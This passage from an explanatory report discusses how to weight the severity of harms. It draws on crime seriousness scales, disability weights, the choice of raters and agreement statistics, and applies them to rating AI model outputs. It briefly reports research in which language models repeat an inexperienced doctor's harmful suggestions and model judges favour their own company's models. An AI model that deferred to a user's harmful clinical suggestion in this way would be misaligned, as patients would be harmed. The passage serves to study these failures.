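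A further problem with national cost estimates is that a weight based on them would rise whenever the police spent more on investigating an offence. ONS cites a Home Office figure of about £59 billion for crime in England and Wales in the year to March 2016, which includes spending on preventing and responding to crime as well as the consequences for victims.

### Asking victims what made it worse

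Lynch and Danner (1993), in *Offense Seriousness Scaling*, proposed keeping surveys but having victims rate the seriousness of crimes they had experienced instead of imaginary ones. Researchers then use regression to estimate how much each feature of the incident, such as the victim's relationship to the offender, adds to the rating. If otherwise similar robberies average 7 out of 10 when the robber had a knife and 5 when he did not, the knife adds 2 points. Economists use the same method to estimate how much a garden adds to the price of a house.

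Victims already know what happened to them, so the method avoids the problem of details missing from written cases, which Lynch and Danner also raise. The researcher still has to record the right features, but can add more later without inventing new cases.

Their own analysis was more suggestive than conclusive, and they offered the method as a complement to written cases. *Judgements of Crime Seriousness* (Pease, 1988) describes how the 1984 British Crime Survey had already collected ratings of both real and imaginary offences. *Taking Crime Seriously* (Ignatans and Pease, 2016) later used victims' ratings to weight crimes in England and Wales. Sherman and colleagues object that victim surveys miss rare and very serious crimes, above all homicide, so the weights for those crimes have to come from another source.

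### Legal and financial records for model outputs

Some harmful outputs resemble crimes that already have weights. These are possible matches, with the weights that Ashby compared:

| Model output | Nearest offence | Cambridge weight | ONS weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages a user to commit suicide | Aiding suicide | 1,095 | 4,392 |
| Writes a death threat for a user to send | Threats to kill | 10 | 280 |
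| Writes abusive messages for a user to send | Harassment | 10 | 39 |
| Builds a fake bank website | Making articles for use in fraud | 2 | 123 |

Encouraging suicide is by far the worst of these offences on both measures. But it counts as much as about 550 fake websites on the Cambridge index and 36 on the ONS score, and only the ONS score gives death threats and harassment different weights.

The law's coverage of online harm is growing. Computer Weekly's *Self-harm and cyberflashing added to online safety offences list* reports that Britain's Online Safety Act has more than 130 priority offences. The list shows which content online services must assess, but it does not rank the offences. Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) combines encouraging suicide and encouraging serious self-harm into one kind of illegal harm. Some of the Act's offences have no sentencing guidelines, so the Cambridge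 index uses the weights of similar crimes for those.

Legal weights are a poor fit for AI harms when the weights depend on intent. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine and the user dies, the closest crime may be death by careless driving, which scores 3 on the Cambridge index. If a user deliberately poisons and kills someone with the chatbot's help, the crime is murder, which scores 5,475. An evaluator who wants to measure harm should give the two deaths similar scores.

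Damages suit such cases better because their main purpose is to compensate a loss. The evaluator should leave out any part of an award meant to punish the company, and remember that private settlements and unreported injuries leave no public figure. Regulators' fines are a weaker guide because they often depend on a company's revenue and how well it cooperated, so two companies can pay very different amounts for the same leak of medical records.

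Many AI harms have no useful record. A model can insult someone, make a lonely user more isolated or spread a political falsehood without breaking a law or causing a loss that a court would compensate. Court records also don't capture gradual harms such as job losses. Catastrophes are too rare to have a typical sentence. For example, the ONS had no recent sentences for treason and gave it the same weight as violent disorder.

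Lynch and Danner's approach could fill part of the gap for harms that reach users directly. A developer could ask people who report a harmful reply to rate what happened to them, then estimate how much the ratings rise with lost money, injury or distress. The method would miss people who died and people who never learned that a model was involved, such as most victims of an AI-written scam.

No single conversion rate connects sentences and survey scores, so an evaluator who used sentences for some harms and survey scores for the rest would get inconsistent weights. If the survey's score for a fatal stabbing is set equal to the ONS weight for murder, one survey point equals about 223 days in prison. At that rate, a $10 theft would have a weight of 380 days, but the ONS weight for shoplifting is 13 days.

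## Choosing who rates

An evaluator who uses ratings instead of court records has to decide whom to ask. Experts know the most about a harm's consequences, people who have suffered it know what it is like, and the general public pays for much of the response. None of these reasons applies to a language model, but it can rate far more cases than people can. These groups often give different ratings, so the choice affects the scores.

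### Experts and the public

The Global Burden of Disease study replaced its panels of health professionals with members of the public for the 2010 disability weights. Professionals have seen many conditions and can compare them, while most people have had only a few, but treating a condition is different from living with it. jefftk doubts that public health experts fully understand what various disabilities are like, though he expects ordinary people to be even worse at judging them.

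A common argument for asking the public is that taxpayers and insurance payers fund health care. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) report in *Whom should we ask?* that in 1996 an American panel on cost-effectiveness recommended using public preferences for decisions about resources. The body that advises the health service in England and Wales also recommends them, while its Swedish counterpart prefers the values of people who have the condition.

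The burden study's old and new weights correlate only weakly, according to jefftk, though the raters were not all that had changed. The weights may differ partly because experts read more into a short description. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* notes that social relationships matter especially to health professionals when they value illnesses. A professional who read "complete hearing loss" might therefore have thought of the isolation that the 2010 description left out.

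Legal professionals and citizens mostly agree about how serious crimes are. A study published in 1981 compared rankings of 14 crimes by 154 prosecutors, public defenders, judges, and probation and parole officers with an earlier survey of citizens. Both groups considered crimes against the person the most serious, especially murder, rape and assault. Citizens took victimless crimes more seriously than the professionals did, and seemed more tolerant of violent crimes.

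The apparent tolerance may come from the ranking task. Anyone who moves a victimless crime up the list of 14 must move another crime down, even if they think the second crime is just as bad as the professionals do. The study also found that citizens judged crimes by a few features and professionals by many. Lawyers disagreed with probation and parole officers when a crime depended on a legal distinction. AI experts may likewise respond to technical features that make no difference to a victim.

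An expert panel's ratings also depend on who agrees to take part. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for 826 of the experts they invited to rate AI risks, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. If people who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the panel's ratings would be too high.

### Why patients and the public disagree

People living with an illness often rate it as less bad than others expect. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes a review in which patients rated their own health as better than the public rated a description of it. When both groups rated hypothetical illnesses, their values were almost identical overall, although patients gave the illnesses lower values in time trade-offs. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* cites one meta-analysis that found no significant difference between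 patients and the public, and a later, larger one that found a significant difference.

One explanation is that patients adapt. Helgesson and colleagues cite the example of a cyclist who becomes paraplegic and takes up wheelchair sport. Other patients get better at using the abilities they still have. In these cases the loss does shrink, and patients are the better judges of life after the first months. But people can also adapt by expecting less, or by denying how limited they have become. Some philosophers compare this to a slave who is content with slavery but still has an interest in being free. If adaptation works this way, patients' answers understate the harm, and there is a case for using the public's answers instead.

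Another explanation is that healthy people mispredict what illness is like. They concentrate on what it takes away and on the shock of falling ill, and overlook the parts of life that stay the same. If so, the remedy would be to ask patients or to inform the public better. *Are preferences over health states informed?* tests this explanation by comparing patients' reports with the public's predictions of how various health states would affect people's activities, enjoyment, independence, relationships and sense of being a burden. Poor descriptions can add to the error. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that anxiety and depression are hard to imagine for someone who has never had them, so two people who read the same description may imagine and value different conditions.

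Patients may also change how they use the scale, which researchers call response shift. Before an illness, a person might take 10 out of 10 to mean running a marathon, and afterwards take it to mean a day without pain. If patients' ratings differ from the public's for this reason, the gap is not evidence of how bad the illness is, and choosing either group's numbers would not fix it. The evaluator should instead ask a question that does not depend on the scale, such as a paired comparison. But response shift probably does not explain the whole gap, because patients who had redefined the scale should also rate hypothetical illnesses differently from the public.

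Healthy people and patients both have trouble telling apart conditions that are far from their own. A healthy person may think paralysis of one side of the body is about as bad with loss of speech as without it, while a patient sees a large difference. Patients may miss differences between states close to full health.

After reviewing 82 articles, Helgesson and colleagues tentatively concluded that patients' experience is the most accurate source for rating health, mainly because they are better informed. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* raises the objection that patients might exaggerate their illness to attract treatment. But patients often rate their health as better than the public rates it, which would weaken their claim to treatment.

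### Victims and targets

Experience seems to have the opposite effect for crime. The Bureau of Justice Statistics report on the 1977 survey found that victims gave higher scores than non-victims. The rating tasks may explain the difference from the health studies. Patients in those studies rated their present lives, while crime victims rated descriptions of crimes and had no reason to report how well they had recovered. Victims may also know about lasting effects, such as fear, that other people overlook. Or they may have thought the modulus, a bicycle theft, less serious than other people did, which would raise their scores for other crimes.

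Ratings of AI harm show a similar pattern. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, but the effect was small. Raters' backgrounds and psychological traits together explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation, while features of the prompts explained 27.3 per cent.

The choice of raters may matter more when a harm is aimed at one group. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 social media comments, most of them prejudiced against disabled people. On a 10-point toxicity scale, 130 disabled people rated the prejudiced comments 7.07 on average, while the automated filters that online platforms use rated them 2.46. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude also gave significantly lower toxicity ratings than the disabled raters. But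 GPT-4, Claude and Llama rated comments as more ableist than disabled people did, especially harmless comments. The models were not consistently too lenient, so adding a fixed amount to their scores would not correct them.

People from the same affected group can rate the same harms differently. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) used four raters with both lived experience of disability and relevant professional expertise. Each gave the highest ratings to the kinds of harm closest to their own disability. They may have understood those harms better or cared about them more, and the ratings fit either explanation. Evaluators who recruit affected people should therefore choose raters with several kinds of experience.

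### When clinicians disagree

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models repeat a doctor's bad suggestions. The researchers wrote 259 next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose across 61 published hospital cases. Clinicians then rated the harm each step could do to the patient, using the World Health Organization's five classes (none, mild, moderate, severe and death).

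A second clinician independently rated 114 of the steps and chose the same class for 78.1 per cent of them. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

- kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The clinicians' kappa was 0.716. It rose to 0.881 when large disagreements counted more than small ones, so most of their disagreements were probably between neighbouring classes.

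The researchers settled the 25 or so disagreements by keeping the worse label. This rule is cautious, but it pushes scores upwards. Extra raters normally make a score more accurate, but under this rule they also make it harsher. Suppose that clinicians looking at a step of moderate harm call it moderate 80 per cent of the time, mild 10 per cent and severe 10 per cent. The chance of a severe label rises from 10 per cent with one rater to 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent with two independent raters and 41 per cent with five.

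The rule also treats similar steps differently, because fewer than half had a second rater who could raise the label. This could affect comparisons between classes. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 59.3 per cent of the mildly harmful steps but only 25.9 per cent of those that could cause death. The published percentages imply that the death class contained 27 steps, so a few disagreements between raters could change its figure noticeably.

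It is better to keep every rater's label, use the median as the severity score, and apply any extra caution when deciding what a model should refuse. This takes at least three raters per case. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) shows that experts can provide this many ratings on a large scale. It includes 12,747 expert annotations of 4,249 treatment options, an average of three per option.

### How well model judges match people

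Model judges agree most closely with experts when both follow detailed instructions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians used a form with 30 specific items to rate each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. GPT-4o rated the conversations with the same form, and its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81.

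The higher figure does not mean the model was better than a clinician, because the consensus of three people is less erratic than one person's rating. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as an additional rater, agreement across the whole group was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. The four model judges they tested missed 15 to 23 per cent of the clinicians' consensus ratings in the most harmful category. All the researchers work for Spring Health, the company that employed the clinicians.

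High raw agreement can be misleading when most cases are harmful. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores for 100 counselling dialogues with the verdicts of two human annotators. The scores matched the verdicts on 78 to 87 per cent of dialogues, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. If two raters each called a random 90 per cent of dialogues harmful, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. The comparison also counted every score from 2 to 5 as harmful, so it did not test whether the model could distinguish slight harm from grave harm.

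Using several model judges doesn't solve the problem if they share the same errors. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), Atil, Gupta and colleagues had three large models and 17 pairs of students rank replies to 984 prompts by harmfulness. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, the models' agreement was 0.70 to 0.79 with each other but 0.53 to 0.60 with the students. Two experts ranked the replies to 85 of the prompts, and they agreed more with the students (0.66) than with any model (0.44 to 0.57). People also judged more of the replies harmful than the models did. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which covers replies to people in a mental health crisis, experts agreed with each other more than with the model judge. The paper suggests that combining judges pulls scores towards the middle of the scale without removing their shared biases.

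Model judges can be stricter or more lenient than clinicians. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that its panel of models tended to be stricter than clinicians where they differed. On clinical safety, the two were within one level of each other 79 per cent of the time. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether chatbots were cautious enough when a patient's message left out important facts. Four model judges approved 66 to 84 per cent of 50 answers, while one independent clinician approved 52 per cent and another 70 per cent, so whether the judges look lenient depends partly on which clinician they are compared with. Afrasyab also found that judges tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model looked safest, so a developer should not rely on its own model as the only judge.

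A model's severity ratings can correlate strongly with the average human rating even when individual raters hardly agree. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of short stories about AI harms from members of the public. Across 234 stories, with six or seven raters each, agreement between raters averaged only 0.07. But o3-mini's severity ratings had a correlation of 0.794 with the average human ratings of 18 other stories, each rated by about 36 people.

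Averaging makes this possible. If the ratings of two individuals correlate at r, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k people is:

- k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.07, this gives 0.31 for groups of six and 0.73 for groups of 36. An evaluator who compares a model with only a few members of the public may therefore reject a model that judges well, because the average of so few people's ratings is too erratic.

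Scores can correlate highly and still be wrong. Barnett and colleagues found that two Claude models consistently gave lower scores than o3-mini, although all the models' scores showed similar changes in harm when a policy changed the story. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a finding by Nasser that models hardly agree on absolute scores (alpha of about 0.042), though each is consistent with itself. Replacing the judge halfway through a series of tests could therefore look like a change in safety.

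A model judge's success on one task is also weak evidence that it will succeed on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as judges of the quality of medical answers, and none matched the agreement between physicians on all five tasks. Evaluators should test a judge on the kind of harm it will rate, and include many serious cases. If 2 per cent of outputs are seriously harmful, a random sample of 500 contains about ten serious cases. A judge that misses a fifth of serious cases would have an 11 per cent chance of catching all ten.

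### Who is accurate and who should decide

Helgesson and colleagues object that many arguments about whom to ask confuse who can judge a harm accurately with who ought to decide. Taxpayers may deserve a say in how hospitals spend money because they fund them, but that does not make them good judges of what paralysis is like. Researchers can test how accurately a group predicts the effects of a harm by comparing its predictions with experience, and they can measure how closely a model judge reproduces the group's ratings. But measuring agreement cannot settle whose values should determine how many privacy breaches are as bad as one injury.

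Evaluators can ask people who have suffered a consequence to correct its description, then have experts estimate how likely it is and a broader group judge how bad it is. If evaluators think the public should set the priorities, they can use a model judge to extend the public's ratings to more cases, but they should test its accuracy against those ratings, not the experts'.

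## Testing agreement between groups and countries

Researchers studying crime seriousness and disease burden have usually reported that people agree about severity whatever their background. But two groups can rank cases in the same order and still give them very different scores. They can also agree overall on a long list of cases while disagreeing about most cases of one kind.

### Four kinds of agreement

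Miethe (1984), in *Types of Consensus in Public Evaluations of Crime*, complained that criminologists had never settled how much agreement, or what type, counts as consensus. He distinguished four types, each with its own test:

| | Across the whole list | Within one type of case |
|---|---|---|
| Relative agreement (same order and pattern) | Correlate the two groups' average scores for all cases | Correlate their averages for violent crimes only, for example |
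| Absolute agreement (same numbers) | Fit a line through the averages for all cases and test whether both groups give the same scores | Run the same test on violent crimes only |

The line in the second row has the form:

- one group's score = a + b × the other group's score

The groups agree absolutely if a is 0 and b is 1. If women rate every crime one point higher than men do, the correlation is 1, but a is also 1, so the groups agree relatively but not absolutely. Both tests use averages, so Miethe also recommends checking how widely the ratings vary within each group.

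Most studies had tested only relative agreement across the whole list, and some treated a correlation above 0.70 as consensus. That threshold is low, because at 0.70 one group's averages account for only about half of the variation in the other's.

### Black and white raters in Baltimore

Miethe applied the tests to ratings that Peter Rossi and colleagues had collected from 125 white and 75 black residents of Baltimore. Each person rated 80 of 140 crimes on a scale from 1 to 9. Four people who worked in criminal justice sorted the crimes into types, and Miethe excluded the 30 crimes they could not place from the separate analyses.

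| Type of crime | Number of crimes | Correlation between black and white averages | Absolute agreement? | Average correlation of one rater with the whole sample's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 140 | 0.897 | No | 0.567 |
| Violent | 30 | 0.936 | Yes | 0.535 |
| Victimless | 12 | 0.933 | No | 0.574 |
| White-collar | 13 | 0.932 | Yes | 0.452 |
| Public order | 29 | 0.837 | Yes | 0.545 |
| Property | 26 | 0.667 | No | 0.419 |

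Two groups' ratings can be highly correlated even when one group rates the crimes as less serious. Black and white raters scored victimless crimes, such as prostitution and drug use, in nearly the same pattern, but white raters scored them lower. For a crime that black raters scored 6 on average, the fitted line predicts an average of 5.1 from white raters.

A "yes" in the table means only that the test found no significant difference, which is more likely when there are few crimes or the ratings are scattered. Public order crimes passed the test and the whole list failed, even though the correlation was lower for public order crimes. An evaluator learns more from the size of the gap between two groups than from whether they pass this test.

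Much of the low correlation between black and white residents' ratings of property crimes may come from disagreement among black residents rather than between the two groups. On these crimes, the average black rater's scores had a correlation of only 0.215 with the black averages, compared with 0.355 for white raters and the white averages. When members of a group agree so little, their average is erratic and cannot closely match another group's.

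Individuals agreed much less than groups did. Across all 140 crimes, the average correlation between two individual raters was 0.311, so a high correlation between group averages is little evidence that any two people would agree. By the formula for averages given earlier, the average ratings of two random groups of 40 such people should still correlate at about 0.95. The observed correlation of 0.897 between black and white raters is slightly lower, which suggests a modest real difference between the two groups.

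Miethe also tested how well race, sex, education, age, experience of crime and some combinations of these predicted the rating of each crime. These characteristics explained 8.8 per cent of the variation for violent crimes, 14.4 per cent for property crimes and 18.7 per cent for victimless crimes. About 100 people rated most of the crimes, and in a sample of that size eight characteristics unrelated to the ratings would explain about 8 per cent of the variation by chance. The 8.8 per cent for violent crimes is therefore hardly evidence that social groups differ, but the 18.7 per cent for victimless crimes is.

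### How a few grave cases produce a high correlation

Robert Figlio asked adult and juvenile offenders in institutions to rate crimes, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.962. Miethe recalculated the correlation without the assaults and got 0.59. Both groups rated assaults far above most other offences, and that shared gap accounted for much of the original correlation.

An invented example shows how extreme this effect can be. Two groups rate six cases:

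| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 90 | 100 |
| Second group | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 90 | 100 |

The groups rank the four minor cases in exactly opposite orders, yet the correlation between their scores is 0.999. The correlation between their ranks is 0.43, which reflects the disagreement better. Using logarithms of the scores would also reduce the influence of the two grave cases.

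A set of model outputs with a few recipes for weapons and many rude or mistaken replies would have the same problem. Nearly everyone would rate the recipes as worst, so the correlation would be high even if raters disagreed completely about the rest. Evaluators should therefore calculate agreement separately for each category of harm, and for mild and severe cases within each category.

### What criminologists wanted agreement to prove

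Criminologists cared about these figures partly because of a dispute over where criminal law comes from. Consensus theorists held that the law reflects values most people share, while conflict theorists held that it reflects the interests of powerful groups. Miethe thought relative agreement was largely irrelevant to this dispute. Rich and poor people might rank crimes identically even if the poor considered drug use minor and the rich considered it grave.

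Jacoby and Cullen (1998), in *The Structure of Punishment Norms*, conclude that neither consensus theory nor conflict theory fits the evidence well. Researchers seldom find universal agreement or clear divisions between interest groups. Theorists on both sides can also dismiss results that don't fit. Consensus theorists can blame the entertainment media for misinforming people, and conflict theorists can say that people who share the views of the powerful have misunderstood their own interests.

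Miethe argued that turning ratings into legal penalties requires absolute agreement, while relative agreement is probably enough for allocating police and prosecutors. Relative agreement is enough if the police only need to know which crimes to deal with first. It is not enough if they divide a budget in proportion to the total severity of crime in each district, because that total depends on how many thefts are as severe as one assault. Two groups can rank the crimes identically and still disagree about which district should get more money.

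### The crime index in other countries

Sellin and Wolfgang expected their crime scores to carry over to other Western societies. They predicted that if researchers repeated the study elsewhere and plotted the new scores against the old on logarithmic scales, the points would form a straight line, with a slope close to 1 if not exactly, or at least a straight line with some other slope. If the slope is 1, a crime rated ten times as serious as another in the original study is also rated ten times as serious in the new one. If the line is straight but has a different slope, each ratio in the new study equals the original ratio raised to a fixed power.

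*The Measurement of Delinquency in Montreal* (Normandeau, 1966) compared the seriousness scores of 232 French Canadian students in Montreal with those of 105 students in Philadelphia. Plotted against each other, the scores fell close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. The slope was 0.647 with Philadelphia on the vertical axis, which means the Montreal students saw wider gaps between crimes. Normandeau's rough summary was that when seriousness tripled in Philadelphia, it rose fivefold in Montreal.

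Akman, Normandeau and Turner (1967), in *The Measurement of Delinquency in Canada*, then surveyed 2,384 students at 13 universities, along with judges, police officers and white-collar workers. The students' national scores came closer to Philadelphia's, with a slope of 1.11. This time Canada was on the vertical axis, so the Canadian ratios were again the wider ones. The published averages give these ratios:

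| Comparison | Philadelphia | Montreal, first study | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing $5,000, compared with stealing $5 | 3.1 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| Robbing someone of $5 with a weapon, compared with stealing $5 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| Forcible rape, compared with stealing a car that is found undamaged | 6.9 | 16.1 | 7.7 |

Akman and colleagues reproduced the first study's result when they questioned new students in Montreal, with a slope of exactly 1 between the old and new scores. Scores from other Canadian groups were also close to the national student scores, with slopes of 0.90 for the Montreal police, 0.93 for English-speaking judges and 0.96 for white-collar workers. But only 158 of the 516 judges the researchers contacted took part, so the judges' scores may not represent the profession.

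The prediction became weaker as evidence accumulated. After the first study, Normandeau limited the claim of equal ratios to groups from the same culture. After the second, he and his colleagues again extended it to other cultures, but claimed only that most slopes would cluster around 1 as researchers added more groups, so a single country with a slope of 0.6 could no longer refute it.

A slope of about 0.6, like the one from the first Montreal study, changes large ratios a great deal. Suppose raters in one country consider a crime 100 times as bad as another. With a slope of 0.6, the ratio in the second country is:

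- 100^0.6 = 15.8

The correlation can still be 1 on logarithmic scales, because all the points can lie on a straight line. If severities can be added, 20 of the lesser crimes would be far less serious than one of the graver crimes in the first country, but more serious in the second.

Such a slope may come from how people in the two countries use numbers rather than from different moral views. In the Stony Brook experiments on magnitude estimation, the same students judged crimes with both numbers and lines, and the slope between the two sets of judgments was 1.6. Reversing the axes would make it roughly 0.6, about the same as the slope between Montreal and Philadelphia. A researcher could test this by having people in both countries rate the lengths of plain lines as well as crimes. If their numbers for the lines differ in the same way, the difference in their crime ratings comes from how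 they use numbers.

The same sum of money can also mean different things in different countries, and Pease, Ireson and Thorpe objected to comparisons among eight countries for this reason. Five dollars may be a few minutes' wages for one theft victim and a day's food for another. The Canadian results fit this concern, since thefts accounted for much of the difference from Philadelphia. When Akman and colleagues left out the five offences that varied only in the sum stolen, the slope fell from 1.11 to 1.06.

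The same sum is a larger loss to a poorer victim, so an evaluator who surveys several countries about AI-assisted fraud should state losses as a share of the victim's monthly income, not just convert dollars at the exchange rate. For the same reason, a theft of a fixed sum is a bad reference case for an international survey.

### Ranking illnesses in 14 countries

Disability weights need a similar test because the Global Burden of Disease study applies one set everywhere. For *Multiple-informant ranking of the disabling effects of different health conditions* (1999), Üstün, Rehm and colleagues asked 241 people in 14 countries to rank 17 conditions, each described on a card, from most to least disabling. They recruited about 15 people per country, including health professionals, policy makers, disabled people and carers.

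The average correlation between two countries was 0.61 on Kendall's tau, a measure based on pairs:

- tau = share of pairs that both countries put in the same order − share of pairs they put in opposite orders

A tau of 0.61 means that two countries typically agreed on the order of about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Luxembourg and Spain agreed on about 94 per cent (tau of 0.87), and the Netherlands and Tunisia on about 65 per cent (tau of 0.29).

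Thirteen of the 17 conditions ranked significantly differently across countries. The rank of HIV infection varied most. People in Egypt and Tunisia ranked it as the most disabling condition, while those in Japan, Luxembourg, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom placed it low. The ranks of quadriplegia and paraplegia hardly varied. The physical consequences of paralysis are much the same everywhere, whereas in 1999 the consequences of HIV depended heavily on whether a patient could get treatment. Üstün and colleagues found that stigma had only a very small effect on the rankings.

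People agreed most about the conditions at the top and bottom of the list and least about those in the middle. This is partly because a condition near either end of a ranking has little room to move further in that direction, while one in the middle can move either way. So agreement about quadriplegia, which came first, and facial vitiligo, which came last, is poor evidence of agreement about alcoholism and deafness.

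Üstün and colleagues concluded that the order of conditions was fairly stable across countries and, except for severe migraine, closely matched the Geneva panel's order. But they also concluded that the differences were large enough to cast doubt on a universal set of weights.

### Did the 2010 survey settle the matter?

Salomon and colleagues disputed the second conclusion with their much larger paired comparison survey. Results from the United States, Peru, Indonesia, Tanzania and the web each correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, and those from Bangladesh correlated at 0.75. They suggested that the earlier study had found more disagreement because its small groups of selected informants were unusual people. They also thought that people in different places had agreed more because the survey asked about health and described symptoms without naming the disease.

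Three differences in method make the studies look further apart than they are. Kendall's tau gives lower figures than an ordinary correlation for the same data, and for normally distributed scores a tau of 0.61 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.82. Averages from 15 people per country also vary much more by chance than averages from thousands. Finally, the 2010 figures are correlations between each survey and a pool that included its own answers, which raises them. The direct correlation between the Tanzanian and web surveys was still high, at 0.89, even though most of the web respondents had a higher education and hardly any of the Tanzanians did.

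Nord (2013) argued in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010* that the study had overstated international agreement. He also objected that nobody had validated the method for converting choices between pairs into weights whose ratios are supposed to be meaningful. His objections are strongest for trade-offs between illness and death, which the household surveys did not cover. The correlations show only that people in different countries broadly agree on which of two people is healthier.

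Short case descriptions may also have affected the result. Salomon and colleagues note that leaving out a detail could hide a real difference between cultures, because people can't disagree about a detail they aren't given. It could also create a false difference if people in different countries fill in the missing detail differently.

### National weights from Japan, China and India

Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, repeated the survey with 37,318 people in Japan. Their weights had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the global ones. Yet 55 of the 226 conditions that both studies covered differed by more than a factor of two:

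| Condition | Global weight, 2013 | Japanese weight | Japanese divided by global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amputated toe | 0.006 | 0.080 | 13 |
| Moderate episode of an infectious disease | 0.051 | 0.424 | 8.3 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 0.427 | 2.3 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 | 0.575 | 0.7 |
| Mild depression | 0.145 | 0.060 | 0.4 |

A thousand blind people account for 187 DALYs a year with the global weight and 427 with the Japanese one. Japanese respondents generally gave higher weights to injuries and to loss of sight and hearing, and lower weights to mental disorders. Careless answers are unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, and respondents who saw a pair again gave the same answer 78 per cent of the time.

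Some of the individual gaps are harder to believe. A moderate episode of an infectious disease received a higher weight than a severe one (0.242), and the weights were also reversed in three other sets of conditions. The translation or wording of the descriptions may have caused these reversals. An analyst should not treat the eightfold gap for moderate infection as a Japanese value judgment without testing the description again.

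The Japanese weights also do not reflect how people in Japan compare illness with death. The survey repeated the population health equivalence questions, but respondents split about evenly no matter how severe the illness was, so the researchers reused the 2010 answers to anchor the Japanese scores.

Small differences in disability weights can have large effects on totals. *Eliciting national and subnational sets of disability weights in mainland China* (2022) derives Chinese weights from a survey of 468,541 people, mostly recruited through health workers' professional networks. Replacing the global weights with these raised the country's total years lived with disability by 14.9 per cent, to 177 million. The totals for mental disorders, heart disease and diabetes fell, but higher weights for common, mild conditions more than offset this.

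If a mild condition affects 100 million people, raising its weight from 0.005 to 0.010 would barely change the correlation between two lists of 200 weights, but it would add 500,000 years lived with disability. The Chinese researchers suspected that culture might explain the lower weights for mental disorders. They attributed the larger shift in the weights for mild conditions mainly to method, because paired comparisons do not reliably distinguish weights that differ by a few thousandths.

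The Chinese weights include implausible results even though they are based on nearly half a million respondents. Hampton, Haigh and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Letter to the editor* that complete hearing loss counts as milder than severe or profound hearing loss under these weights, and tuberculosis counts as milder in people who also have HIV. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct errors that arise when many people misread a description in the same way.

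Evidence from poorer communities also counts against a universal set of weights. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) used paired comparisons in Lavender Hill, a deprived part of Cape Town. The local weights differed significantly from the global ones, according to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*. In *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018*, weights from two Indian states had a rank correlation of 0.82 with each other but only 0.104 with the global weights. The Indian comparison covers only about a dozen conditions, so a few large differences could have greatly lowered the correlation with the global weights. The two states may also agree partly because their surveys came from the same project.

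Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014) found in *Review of disability weight studies* that weights varied widely between studies, but they still preferred a single global set for comparing countries. If Japan and Tanzania each used their own weights, a higher burden of blindness in Japan could mean either that blindness was more common there or that people there rated it as more severe. There is a stronger case for local weights when making decisions within one country, such as how to divide a hospital budget. A company that offers one chatbot worldwide could use common weights to compare versions of the model and check whether local weights would change its decisions in a particular country.

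### Where people disagree about harmful prompts

The best evidence on agreement about AI harms concerns requests to a model rather than its replies. Li and colleagues built the PluriHarms dataset to find where people disagree. They started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to clearly harmful. They then selected 150 prompts for people to rate from 0 to 100. Raters saw a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help trafficking children as an example of 100.

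Nearly two thirds of the prompts selected for PluriHarms came from the three middle levels of intended harm, and only about 2 per cent came from the lowest and highest levels. Crime surveys, by contrast, tend to include many cases that everyone finds trivial or appalling. Agreement on PluriHarms will therefore look worse than on an ordinary sample of prompts, most of which are harmless, but it is more informative about the requests that developers find hard to judge.

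People disagreed most about prompts of intermediate to high harm, between levels 0.4 and 0.8 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1. One contested prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A rater may picture a nurse, a student or a person in danger asking this, and the prompt doesn't indicate which.

The 0-to-100 scale produces part of this pattern. When the average rating is 50, half of the raters can choose 0 and half 100, which gives a standard deviation of 50. When the average is 95, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 22. Ratings near either end therefore have to be closer together, even if raters differ just as much about how bad the cases are. A scale without an upper limit would show whether people agree about the gravest requests or only appear to agree because ratings stop at 100.

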